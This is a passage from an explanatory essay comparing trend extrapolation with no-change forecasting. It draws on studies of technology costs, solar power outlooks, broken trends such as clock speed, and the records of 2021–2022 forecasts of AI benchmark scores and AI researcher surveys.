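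Participants misjudged the benefit of slowing the outbreak even more than they misjudged its growth. In the experiment with the 974 cases, slowing growth from 26% to 9% a day would have prevented 986,330 cases, but the median answer was 8,600. Even the participants who saw doubling times gave a median answer of only 82,000. Anyone who adjusts a growth rate intuitively is likely to misjudge how much the adjustment changes the forecast.

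A damped trend would have been closer than an exponential after a few months but would still have had the wrong shape, because with φ between 0 and 1, a rising forecast levels off and never falls. Real outbreaks shrank when people kept apart and grew again when restrictions ended or a more infectious variant arrived. A damping factor chosen from early March case counts could not have accounted for the lockdowns later that month.

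## How the two habits fared for other technologies

Some technologies have kept getting cheaper at a fairly steady rate for decades, so they are a closer comparison for AI than disease outbreaks, which rise and fall within months. Researchers have used records of technology costs to test forecasting rules on thousands of past cases. The results mostly favour extending the trend, at least for technologies that had already been getting cheaper.

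### Tests on past costs

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared six rules for forecasting the inflation-adjusted unit cost of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They used hindcasting, which means fitting each rule to the data up to a past year and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. Their records covered 10 to 39 years.

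Two of the rules, Moore's law and Wright's law, are well known. Moore's law began as Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Under the general form of the law, a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 after studying aeroplanes, the cost falls by a fixed percentage every time the total number ever produced doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and those from Moore's law were nearly as good.

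*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found Wright's law only slightly better. In the vast majority of cases, the two rules' errors had the same direction and a similar size, so checking one rule against the other gives a forecaster little independent confirmation.

The rules agree because production usually grows exponentially too. Suppose a product gets 10% cheaper every year and its total production doubles every three years. Its cost then falls by 27% with each doubling (0.9³ ≈ 0.73), so Wright's law with a 27% fall per doubling gives the same forecast as Moore's law with a 10% fall per year. If production later slows to a doubling every six years, Moore's law still implies a fall of 10% a year, but Wright's law implies only about 5%. Nagy and colleagues couldn't test which is right, because their database had too few cases in which production didn't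 grow exponentially.

AI forecasters have a similar problem. Computing power and measured progress have risen together, so forecasters can't clearly tell from the past what would happen to progress if spending levelled off.

A more complicated rule from the economist William Nordhaus, which combined time and total production, matched past data well but forecast so poorly that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the main comparison. The remaining rules had fairly similar errors, and those errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules.

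### How quickly the errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors from extending a cost trend should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the log of the cost, μ is its average yearly change, and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each shock has a permanent effect. If a shortage raises this year's cost, next year's forecast starts from the higher cost and does not include a return to the old trend line.

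To forecast τ years ahead, the forecaster averages the last m yearly changes, multiplies the average by τ and adds the result to the latest log cost. The variance of the error is then

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from shocks between now and the forecast date. The second comes from error in the estimate of μ, since a small mistake in the yearly rate adds up over τ years. When the forecast covers more years than the record, the second term is larger.

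The cost of solar panels, for example, fell by about 10% a year, and K was about 0.15. The table shows the typical error (one standard deviation) for a forecaster with 33 past yearly changes and for one with only five.

| Years ahead | Typical error with 33 past changes | Typical error with 5 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factor of 1.16 | Factor of 1.18 |
| 5 | Factor of 1.4 | Factor of 1.6 |
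| 10 | Factor of 1.7 | Factor of 2.3 |
| 20 | Factor of 2.3 | Factor of 4.5 |

The length of the record hardly matters for next year's forecast but matters a great deal for one 20 years ahead. The central forecast for ten years ahead is 37% of today's cost, with a typical range of 21% to 63% using the long record and 16% to 84% using the short one.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula with 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes. The squared errors grew with distance roughly as the formula implies, but they were about twice as large. One likely reason is that good and bad years came in runs, which the simple model ignores. Adding a correlation between successive years made the predicted errors match the actual ones. The researchers chose the strength of this correlation to produce that match, so getting the overall size right isn't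 strong evidence for the model. A single value worked at nearly every distance, which is more impressive.

They then used the corrected model to forecast solar panel prices from 2013 onward. They expected the price to keep falling by about 10% a year, with roughly a 5% chance that it would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. Such a forecast is useful largely because a planner can use that 5% to judge how much to rely on the trend.

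Forecast errors shrank as Farmer and Lafond increased m, the length of the record used for each forecast, from 4 to 16. The drop was about as large as expected if each technology had a constant underlying rate of progress. This counts against relying on only the last year or two of an AI trend. But the argument for a short window in AI is that the rate of progress changed around 2024, whereas most of these technologies behaved as if their rates were constant.

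There was also some support for damping, since costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast more than 11 years ahead, although few technologies had records long enough to test this. Technologies that improved faster also improved less regularly. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by an average of 57% a year, but in a typical year the cost could easily be more than twice or less than half what the trend implied.

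The same model shows when a no-change forecast is better. Someone who predicts no change has an error variance of K²τ + μ²τ², because they ignore the drift entirely. This is larger than the trend forecaster's variance whenever

|μ| > K/√m

Extending the trend is better on average if the yearly rate is larger than the likely error in measuring it, however far ahead the forecast is. For solar panels with five past changes, the likely error is 0.15/√5, or 0.067, which is less than the rate of 0.10, so extending the trend is better. Aluminium fell in cost by only about 2% a year, with a K of 0.08. With five past changes the likely error is 0.036, so forecasting no change is better, but with 39 changes the error falls to 0.013 and extending the trend is better. These results assume that the underlying rate stays the same, which a sceptic about AI trends would dispute.

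### Formulas against experts

Energy researchers often use expert elicitation, in which they ask specialists for a range of possible future costs and the probability of each. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested such forecasts, and forecasts from versions of Moore's and Wright's laws, against costs in 2019. The forecasts covered six energy technologies and dated from various past years.

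*Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, reports that the formulas' ranges contained the real cost much more often than the experts' did. The formulas' medians were also closer for five of the six technologies. The experts' ranges were generally narrower, at least in forecasts for 2030, so the experts were probably too confident as well as too pessimistic.

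Both methods, including trend extrapolation, expected too little progress. Their median cost forecasts were higher than the real cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues suggest that new policies, markets and social pressure had changed the whole energy sector. If so, the six results were not independent tests, because the same policies could have pushed several costs down together. The forecasts covered at most ten years, and the researchers say their comparison doesn't show that formulas are better in most cases.

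Wind power costs also fell faster than most experts had expected in a 2015 survey, according to Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions*. Over about five years, each doubling of onshore wind production cut costs by 35 to 46%, two to four times the long-term rate. A forecaster who extended the long-term trend would have underestimated the drop, though by less than one who expected costs to stay the same.

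Experts have a poor record outside energy too. Savage, Davis and colleagues note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (2021) that retrospective reviews have found many expert technology forecasts inaccurate and often seriously overconfident, with actual values falling outside the predicted range too often. A formula can also be overconfident, but its past errors show how wide its range should be.

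Formulas need data, though, and new technologies don't have much. One solution is to ask experts about something they can judge well. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much each installation needs customising. Researchers then look up how quickly costs fell for technologies with similar ratings. When they tried this on solar and wind power, the predicted ranges overlapped 83 to 100% with the real costs. This seems better than asking experts to guess the final cost, because their ratings are used only to choose the reference class, and the rate comes from the historical record.

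### Solar power in the official outlooks

Official forecasts of solar power are the best-known example of failing to extend a trend. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from nine teams that model the economy and climate for use in climate policy. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year.

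The average projection implied that solar costs would fall 23% over ten years, but they fell 80%. Costs had been falling roughly 10% a year for decades, and extending that rate would have given a fall of 65%, which is still too small but much closer than any of the projections.

Many of the models contained Wright's law, so the modellers knew about the trend. They overrode it with limits on how quickly countries could install solar power and how far its cost could fall. Without such limits, a model that minimizes the cost of the energy system can project solar power growing impossibly fast. But nobody knew what the right limits were, and real costs repeatedly fell below the assumed minimums. Each limit could only make the forecast more pessimistic, so the errors didn't cancel out.

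Way and colleagues' own method did well for solar power, wind and batteries, with most later costs inside the 95% range. The test was easier than real forecasting in one respect. Wright's law requires figures for future production, and the researchers used the actual figures, which a forecaster in 2010 would also have had to predict.

Forecasts of production were also far too low. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes a yearly World Energy Outlook with several scenarios. Its best-known scenario of the 2010s assumed that governments would keep their policies and renew them when they expired. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* charts this scenario across editions. Each new edition started from the latest, higher figure for yearly solar installations and projected that they would stay at that level.

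These scenarios added the same amount of solar power every year, so the world's total still grew. They were constant-increment forecasts, like the one that gave 103 for the invented series, while the real series was growing exponentially. The IEA seems to have reasoned that policy drove the growth, so constant policy would mean constant installations. Koomey objects that installations had grown for a decade under existing policies. Even if the world installed the same amount every year, total production would keep rising and solar power would get cheaper, which should attract more buyers.

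Greenpeace, like the IEA, assumed that solar power would grow more slowly than it did. *Why solar keeps being underestimated* (Creutzig, 2017) reports that the IEA expected solar capacity to grow by 16 to 32% a year between 1998 and 2010, while the real average was 38%. Greenpeace, which wanted solar power to succeed, expected high initial growth to fade to between 24 and 32% a year. Because growth compounds, doubling the rate from 19 to 38% a year raises ten-year growth from 5.7-fold to 25-fold.

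Forecasters may also have worried about looking foolish. The energy researcher Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict that a cost will fall 80% in ten years, although the cost of solar power had fallen that much. This fear would lead experts to forecast too small a fall even if they privately believed the trend would continue.

#### The IEA's defence

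In *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*, published after its 2018 outlook, the IEA explained why it expected slower growth. Yearly installations had been growing by 27% a year and had reached 97 gigawatts (GW) in 2017. At that rate, they would pass 200 GW in 2020 and 2,100 GW in 2030, more than six times the capacity of all power stations built in 2015. China accounted for 75% of recent growth, and its installations had just declined. Solar power also becomes less valuable as more is built, because all the panels produce electricity at the same time of day.

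The IEA could also point to wind power. Wind energy had kept getting cheaper, yet annual installations fell from a record 65 GW in 2015 to 44 GW in 2017. A good forecast of a technology's cost therefore isn't enough to predict how much it will be used.

The world installed about 140 GW of solar power in 2020, well below the extended trend. In 2024 it installed about 600 GW, somewhat more than the 517 GW that growth of 27% a year from 2017 would have given. A forecast that installations would stay at 97 GW a year would have been too low both times, by a factor of six in 2024.

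Extrapolating a different solar trend, the growth in energy production, gave a much worse result. Farmer and Lafond calculated that solar could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if it kept growing at its historical rate. In 2024 it supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity, and a smaller share of all energy. They had warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from its exponential trend, and they gave no error range for this forecast. A damped trend would have predicted solar's share of energy better than either a flat line or an exponential.

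The IEA's methods worked for quantities that change slowly, but not for solar power, the fastest-changing of its headline numbers. According to pv magazine, a study of all the World Energy Outlooks from 1993 to 2022 found that projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, while those for solar power were much too low.

### Trends that broke

Extending a line has also failed badly, sometimes because a measured trend ended and sometimes because there was never a measured trend to extend.

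The growth in airliner speed was a real trend that ended. The Douglas DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 320 km/h, and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 960 km/h. At the same growth rate, airliners would have reached about 2,900 km/h by 1980. Concorde carried passengers at more than 2,100 km/h from 1976, but it burned a lot of fuel and airlines retired it in 2003. Today's airliners fly slightly slower than the 707. Air resistance rises sharply near the speed of sound, so engineers had a specific reason to expect trouble at a known speed, one that a forecaster who looked only at past speeds would have missed.

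Processor clock speed, the number of basic steps a chip takes per second, also rose for decades, from about 0.74 million in Intel's first microprocessor in 1971 to 3.8 billion in 2004, doubling every 2.7 years on average. At that rate it would have passed 600 billion by 2024. But the fastest mass-market chips of 2024 reached about 6 billion, because higher speeds produced more heat than the chips could get rid of.

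Manufacturers responded by putting several processors on each chip, and the number of transistors kept rising. Extrapolating the clock speed trend in 2004 would have produced forecasts that were wrong by a factor of about 100, a much larger error than extrapolating transistor counts. Transistor count was the broader measure, and it kept rising because engineers could switch to another way of using the extra transistors. The trend in an AI index that combines many benchmarks may continue longer than the trend in a single benchmark for a similar reason, but progress on all the benchmarks could still slow at once if it depends on the same supply of money or computing power.

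The cost of nuclear electricity in the United States generally rose, by a factor of two or three, and for several decades experts' forecasts of it were too low by about a factor of three, according to Farmer and Lafond. This wasn't a failure of extrapolation, because costs had no downward trend to extend. A forecaster who assumed that costs would at least stay the same would have avoided part of the error. The measured trend in the amount of nuclear power did break. Way and colleagues point out that it grew about as fast in the 1970s as solar and wind power have grown recently, and then levelled off. Nuclear power's rising costs were a warning sign that is absent for solar power.

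Predictions about driverless cars had much less data behind them. In April 2019 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. No measured growth in driverless trips supported that number. Five years later, driverless cars provided only a fraction of a percent of ride-hailing trips in the United States. Musk's prediction came from the inside view, so its failure is weak evidence about how well extending a measured trend works.

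Magazine lists of coming breakthroughs have a similar weakness. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* reviews the poor predictions made by MIT's *Technology Review*. The paper suggests that the magazine probably paid too much attention to new science, and that watching for technologies that are improving rapidly might work better. Lasers and computer chips, for example, improved quickly for decades and became useful in one industry after another.

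Trends can also break upwards. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) finds signs that the cost of launching cargo into space began to fall faster around 2010. Its central forecast is based on the years since then and has the cost falling from about $3,800 a kilogram to $300 by 2040. Research cited by Nagy and colleagues finds that computers have also improved faster than exponentially over long periods. Someone who extended the early trend in computing would have predicted too little progress. The possibility of a break is therefore a reason to widen the range of a forecast. It justifies a lower central forecast only if downward breaks are more common or if something specific is about to slow progress.

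### Technologies that never got cheaper

Way and colleagues say that for the vast majority of technologies, costs after inflation have stayed roughly constant. Coal costs about what it did in 1890. Miners have become much better at finding and extracting it, but they have also used up the coal that was easiest to reach. Companies have captured and stored carbon dioxide for about 50 years, mostly to help extract oil, and the cost hasn't fallen.

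A forecaster who picked a technology at random and knew nothing else about it should start by assuming that its cost won't change. The impressive results for trend extrapolation come from a selected group. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol and maize. Because they used each technology's full record to decide which to remove, the test left out some cases in which a forecaster might have seen a few good years and extended a trend that then disappeared.

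The original 66 were not a random sample either. Nagy and colleagues included every technology for which they could find at least ten years of data without a gap. Products that failed early seldom have ten years of published prices, so failures are probably missing from the database. The effect is likely to be strongest in the longest forecasts, because a forecast 20 years ahead can be scored only if somebody was still recording the price 20 years later.

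This selection matters a great deal for new technologies, but less for those with a long record of improvement, because a forecaster can see that those belong to the selected group. The XPT participants who were too optimistic about green hydrogen and direct air capture were forecasting technologies with little history. Way and colleagues' method was also less accurate for electrolysers, the machines that make green hydrogen, because their record was so short and erratic, though the method's wide forecast ranges reflected the uncertainty.

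### How far AI resembles solar panels

AI has a clear record of improvement on many measures, so it is more like solar panels than coal. METR's time horizons almost certainly meet the condition for extrapolating the trend rather than predicting no change, because their rise has been far larger than the scatter around it.

However, METR's series began in 2019, so it gives only about seven yearly changes. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, this means that uncertainty about the growth rate exceeds uncertainty from new shocks in any forecast more than seven years ahead. For a forecast based only on the faster trend since 2024, this happens after two or three years. Testing more AI systems each year wouldn't help much, because the estimated rate in a random walk depends only on the first and last values and the time between them. A more reliable estimate requires more years of data.

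The measures also differ. Nearly all the tests used the cost of a unit that stayed roughly the same, such as a kilogram of a chemical or a kilowatt-hour of electricity, while a time horizon or a benchmark score measures ability, in steps that may not be equal. The closest equivalent in AI would be the cost of getting a fixed result, such as a given score on a given benchmark. A forecaster could extend the trend in that cost more confidently than the trend in the best score, because the cost studies tested the same kind of quantity.

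These studies also didn't test the people who usually make status-quo forecasts. The experts in Meng and colleagues' comparison were energy specialists, and the official solar outlooks came from professional modellers. Their errors show that even specialists can expect a strong trend to fade sooner than it does. A skilled generalist who looked up the price of solar panels in 2010 might have made the same mistake, or might have noticed that prices had been falling for thirty years and used that decline as the base rate.

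## Forecasts of AI benchmarks made in 2021 and 2022

Researchers could test cost forecasts against decades of prices, but AI benchmarks seldom last that long. A benchmark may be only a few months old when forecasters first have to predict its scores, and AI systems may be close to a perfect score before there is a clear trend. Several groups recorded forecasts of benchmark scores in 2021 and 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Most of them underestimated progress on language and mathematics.

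### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley set up a contest to predict the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform where skilled generalists earn money for accurate forecasts. They gave a probability distribution for each score, so Steinhardt could check both their central forecasts and the ranges they considered 90% likely.

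| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Within the 90% range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from mathematics contests | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising what happens in a video | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

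The forecasts for the two vision benchmarks were within four points of the results, and forecasters expected slightly too much progress on altered images. The forecasters badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, two language-model benchmarks.

The forecasters expected fast, steady growth in MATH scores. The best score in 2021 was 6.9%, and they predicted 12.7% for 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. These forecasts implied that the odds of solving a problem would roughly double every year. But the odds rose nearly 14-fold in the first year, and the 2022 score almost reached the level forecast for 2025.

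The timing of the deadline made the first year's error look unusually large. Google's language model Minerva scored 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due. The previous record was about 7%. If the deadline had been one day earlier, a no-change forecast would have been almost exactly right and the Hypermind forecasters would have seemed too optimistic. The second year's result removes most of the doubt about whether they underestimated progress, because the best score in June 2023 was 69.6%, more than three times what they had predicted in 2021.

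It's hard to say what extending the trend would have meant for MATH, because Steinhardt's group had only just released it and the only results came from versions of two language models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. Forecasters who wanted a past growth rate would have had to take one from other benchmarks. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's release. A single benchmark is a poor base rate, and a forecaster could have chosen one that stayed hard for years, but LAMBADA suggests that the forecasters' distributions for MATH should have been wider.

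Steinhardt considered whether these forecasters were bad at the task. The prizes were small, at $5,000 per benchmark, or about $20 per person for each yearly question. Hypermind's interface sometimes limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which could have made their 90% ranges too narrow. The forecasters may also have been more used to geopolitics than to AI.

More specialised forecasters were also surprised. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast the best MATH score in 2026, with no limit on the width of its distribution. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% by then, and Minerva reached that score four years early. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, also forecast the 2022 scores. He thought a better interface might have brought the MMLU result inside his 90%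 range, but the MATH result would very probably still have been above his 95th percentile.

Steinhardt had expected even less progress than the Hypermind forecasters. Their forecast of 52% on MATH by 2025 surprised him, and he raised his own expectations. He suspected that the typical machine learning researcher would have done worse still. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because its problems were so far beyond what AI systems could do. But nobody had asked a sample of researchers for forecasts.

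### After the first surprise

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower. The MMLU result fell at his 66th percentile. Both are ordinary outcomes for a good forecast. Metaculus had forecast slightly more progress than Steinhardt on the same date, and he judged its forecasts a little better than his own.

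Hypermind's forecasters had until mid-August, so they could use another month of news and Steinhardt's published reasoning. They did well on MATH, where their range was narrower than his and still included the result. On MMLU, the result was again far above almost everything they had considered likely. Their median in July had been 72.5%, and Steinhardt had objected at the time that combining the strengths of two existing systems, Minerva and Chinchilla, would give 74.2%. The forecasters were therefore predicting a lower score for the following summer than developers could probably have achieved with methods they already had. One Hypermind forecaster thought that the site's display of the current score had anchored less informed people to it.

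The XPT participants forecast the same two benchmarks, but for 2024 and 2030. In their first round, around July 2022, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, so they thought it very unlikely that an AI system would score much above what Minerva had just achieved. Some of them had probably not heard about Minerva. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in later rounds, and at least one participant cited the results of Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

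The AI experts' median for MATH in 2024 was 80%, and Steinhardt's was 80.7%. The best score by the start of 2025 was 94.8%, according to Barnett's *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025* (2021), a Metaculus question with its own rules about what counted. This was well above Steinhardt's median but below his 95th percentile of 97.5%. He thought his wider range came from practice, since people new to forecasting tend to underestimate how wide a 95% range needs to be.

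### The XPT accuracy study

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a study of the XPT's accuracy, based on the 38 of its 172 questions that had known outcomes by then. (The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the 169 participants. Some other accounts give the two numbers the other way round, which makes no difference to the results here.)

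The study covers four AI benchmarks: the Olympiad, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which consists of questions about long texts. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

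For the three test scores, these figures are best read as the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one. Over many independent questions, good forecasters should give some low and some high probabilities to what happens, with an average of about 50%. The superforecasters gave low probabilities to all four outcomes. The experts gave higher ones, including 43.5% for one outcome, and only the Olympiad result was very surprising given their forecasts.

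Unlike some other crowds, the Metaculus community overestimated AI performance on QuALITY. On elifland's question *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (2022), which covered the test's harder questions, the community forecast 80.6 and the result was 69.7. This forecast is probably from shortly before the question closed, when people knew much more than the XPT participants had known in 2022.

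#### Hydrogen and carbon capture

On the climate questions, by contrast, both groups overestimated progress. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

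The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters on all six questions, which made them more accurate on the four about AI and less accurate on the two about climate. People who choose to work on a technology may generally expect more from it. If so, the AI experts may have done better partly because AI was the field where optimistic forecasts were more accurate.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, with a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of XPT participants. That is roughly the difference between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and could easily be chance. Members of the public did far worse, at about the 3rd percentile of XPT participants. So the tournament could detect a large difference in accuracy, but it didn't find one between superforecasters and experts. (Nor did accuracy go with any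 particular view of long-term risk.)

#### The two simple rules

Individual participants did not beat either the no-change rule or the trend rule. The no-change rule uses only the latest value, but the trend rule's forecast depends on which years and scale the forecaster chooses, especially for a new benchmark.

Suppose that in July 2022 we had applied both rules to MATH, using only the scores of 6.9% in 2021 and 50.3% in 2022.

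| Rule | Forecast for June 2023 | Forecast for June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.3% | 50.3% |
| Add the last year's gain in points | 93.7% | 137% |
| Multiply the odds by the same factor again | 93.3% | 99.5% |

The actual score in June 2023 was 69.6%, so the no-change forecast was 19 points too low and both trend forecasts were about 24 points too high. A year and a half later the best score was 94.8%, far above the no-change forecast and much closer to the forecast the odds rule would have given. The middle row's forecast of 137% for 2024 is impossible. The XPT's trend rule was more useful for the tournament's many slow-moving quantities, which had longer records and were not close to an upper limit.

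Taking the median of a group's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, much more than the difference between superforecasters and experts. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that they beat the trend rule. A median removes errors that differ from person to person, such as one forecaster's excessive caution and another's excitement, but not an error that most of the group shares. Most participants seem to have shared an error on AI.

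The trend rule's success is good evidence for checking a forecast against the current trend, at least for forecasts two or three years ahead. It is weaker evidence about AI in particular, because the result covers all 38 questions and only a small share of them were about benchmark scores.

### Surveys of AI researchers

*Through a Glass Darkly* (Alexander, 2023) grades two surveys in which Katja Grace and her colleagues asked people who had published at leading machine learning conferences when AI would reach 32 milestones, ranging from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. The first survey, in 2016, had 352 respondents. The second repeated the questions in the summer of 2022 with about 740 respondents, of whom only about 6% had taken part in the first.

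The 2016 forecasts look very good. By Alexander's count, the researchers predicted six milestones too early and six too late, and only one outcome fell outside their 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would have beaten the best humans at the video game Angry Birds by then. Their median date for AI that could write a high-school history essay was 2023, the year Alexander gives for it. Eleven of their median dates had arrived by 2023, and he counts five of those milestones as achieved, close to the half we would expect from well-calibrated medians.

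The grading involves judgment, though. Alexander counts two milestones, transcribing speech as well as a human and building a 3D model from a video, as achieved when he grades the 2016 survey but not when he grades the 2022 one. The 2016 researchers had predicted both for 2026. If he had not counted these two, only four milestones would have come earlier than predicted, and the researchers would look slightly too optimistic.

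The 2022 survey did much worse. When Alexander was writing in 2023, nine milestones had arrived before the researchers' median dates. None had arrived late, but this is limited evidence because the earliest median date was 2024. Eight of the nine also arrived before the date by which the researchers had given them a 10% chance of arriving, which is stronger evidence against the forecasts.

AI had already met some of the milestones before the survey. The AI system Pluribus had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, and Alexander's judges agreed that this met the milestone of playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker. The 2022 respondents gave that milestone a median date of 2027. They may have assumed that a question about the future couldn't refer to something that had already happened, but they did no better on five milestones that were still unmet. They expected these to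 take between four and ten years, and ChatGPT met them about three months after the survey.

Alexander suspects that similar experts did so well in 2016 and so badly in 2022 because many of them had no worked-out view and gave a number of years that sounded reasonable. They might answer "six years" for a task that seems moderately hard, whatever year they are asked. If AI then does the task in 2023, the 2016 forecast is off by one year and the 2022 forecast by five, so the earlier respondents look more skilled even though both groups used the same method.

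He tests this by comparing the 2016 and 2022 surveys. If researchers had stuck to the same calendar dates, their predictions would not have moved. If they had always predicted the same number of years ahead, the predicted dates would have moved six years later. The median shift was three years. Some of that shift could be a sensible response to slow progress on particular tasks, but progress in those six years was not generally slow.

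The researchers' answers also depended heavily on the wording. In 2016, their median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2061. When Grace asked about every occupation instead of every task, the median was 2138. The order in which the 2022 respondents expected AI to reach the milestones barely correlated with the actual order (the correlation was between 0.1 and 0.2).

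The 2016 survey is weak evidence that AI researchers can forecast AI well. Neither survey tests trend extrapolation well, because hardly any of the milestones had a measured trend. For example, experts had no data on how quickly AI was progressing toward writing a bestselling novel.

Researchers revised their forecasts in response to the surprises. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in the next survey, a year later, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in 2022. The median date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. A well-founded forecast shouldn't move that far in one eventful year, which again suggests that many respondents had started without firm views.

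Experienced forecasters seem to find AI harder than other subjects too. Alexander cites data that Vasco Grilo collected on 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. Grilo compared the site's forecasts with Laplace's rule of succession, which says that something that has happened s times in n chances has a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) of happening next time. An event that hasn't happened in eight years, for example, gets 10% for the ninth. Metaculus beat this rule on the AI questions, but by only 0.88 points on its scoring scale, compared with 1.25 across all questions. Alexander notes that the AI questions may simply have been harder. The sample of 56 is also small.

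### How many surprises were there?

The XPT's four AI results look like overwhelming evidence against the superforecasters if we treat them as independent events. Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives about a 1 in 32,000 chance of results that high on all four benchmarks. Multiplying the experts' probabilities gives about 1 in 500, so the results would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts.

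But the four benchmarks are closely related. A method that makes language models much better at reasoning is likely to raise scores on mathematics problems, exams and questions about long texts. GPT-4 set the MMLU record that counted in June 2023, and a version of GPT-4 with extra training set the record on MATH. Forecasters also recognised the connection. After Minerva's MATH result, the Metaculus forecast for an Olympiad gold reportedly moved from about ten years away to about seven.

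If the four results instead depended entirely on one cause, any progress fast enough for Olympiad gold would also have produced the other three scores. The chance of all four would then equal the chance of Olympiad gold, the least likely of them, which the superforecasters put at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%.

| Assumption | Superforecasters | Experts | How much more likely on the experts' forecasts |
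|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent results | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 500 | 65 times |
| One shared cause | 1 in 43 | 1 in 12 | 3.7 times |

The correct value lies between the two rows, probably much closer to the second. The Olympiad is the strongest candidate for a separate surprise, because AI systems won gold only after reasoning models had arrived in late 2024. A factor of about four still favours the experts, but one or two good climate forecasts could cancel it.

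The other records add few independent cases. Steinhardt's contest also used MATH and MMLU, so its two large misses were early signs of the same progress that surprised the XPT participants. Five of the nine early milestones in the 2022 survey came from ChatGPT alone. Both XPT groups had forecast slow growth in spending on AI training, and if that forecast was too low, it would have lowered their forecasts for every benchmark that improves with more computing power.

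Forecasters in these years underestimated mainly the progress of language models. Results on the vision benchmarks in Steinhardt's contest were close to the forecasts. Researchers in 2016 had expected AI systems to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but the systems still couldn't do so in 2023, and they hadn't beaten Angry Birds either. Raising every AI forecast by the same amount in response to the MATH result would have made some forecasts less accurate.

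The shared cause only partly excuses the forecasters. A forecaster who knows that one development could raise many scores together should use wider ranges for all of them, and the superforecasters' first-round ranges on MATH were far too narrow.

### Why did the experts do better?

The XPT's experts may have done better on AI by extending trends, but the scores can't show how anyone reached a forecast.

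Alternatively, the experts may have had better information about the present. Steinhardt suggests that they may have done better in the first round simply because they had heard about Minerva. A no-change forecast for MATH made on 29 June 2022 would have been about 7%, and one made two days later would have been 50%. An expert who knew the new record and a superforecaster who didn't could use the same method and differ by more than 40 points. One XPT participant had learned GPT-4's MMLU score months before the public did, and so stayed out of that question. Others may have heard rumours without knowing a result.

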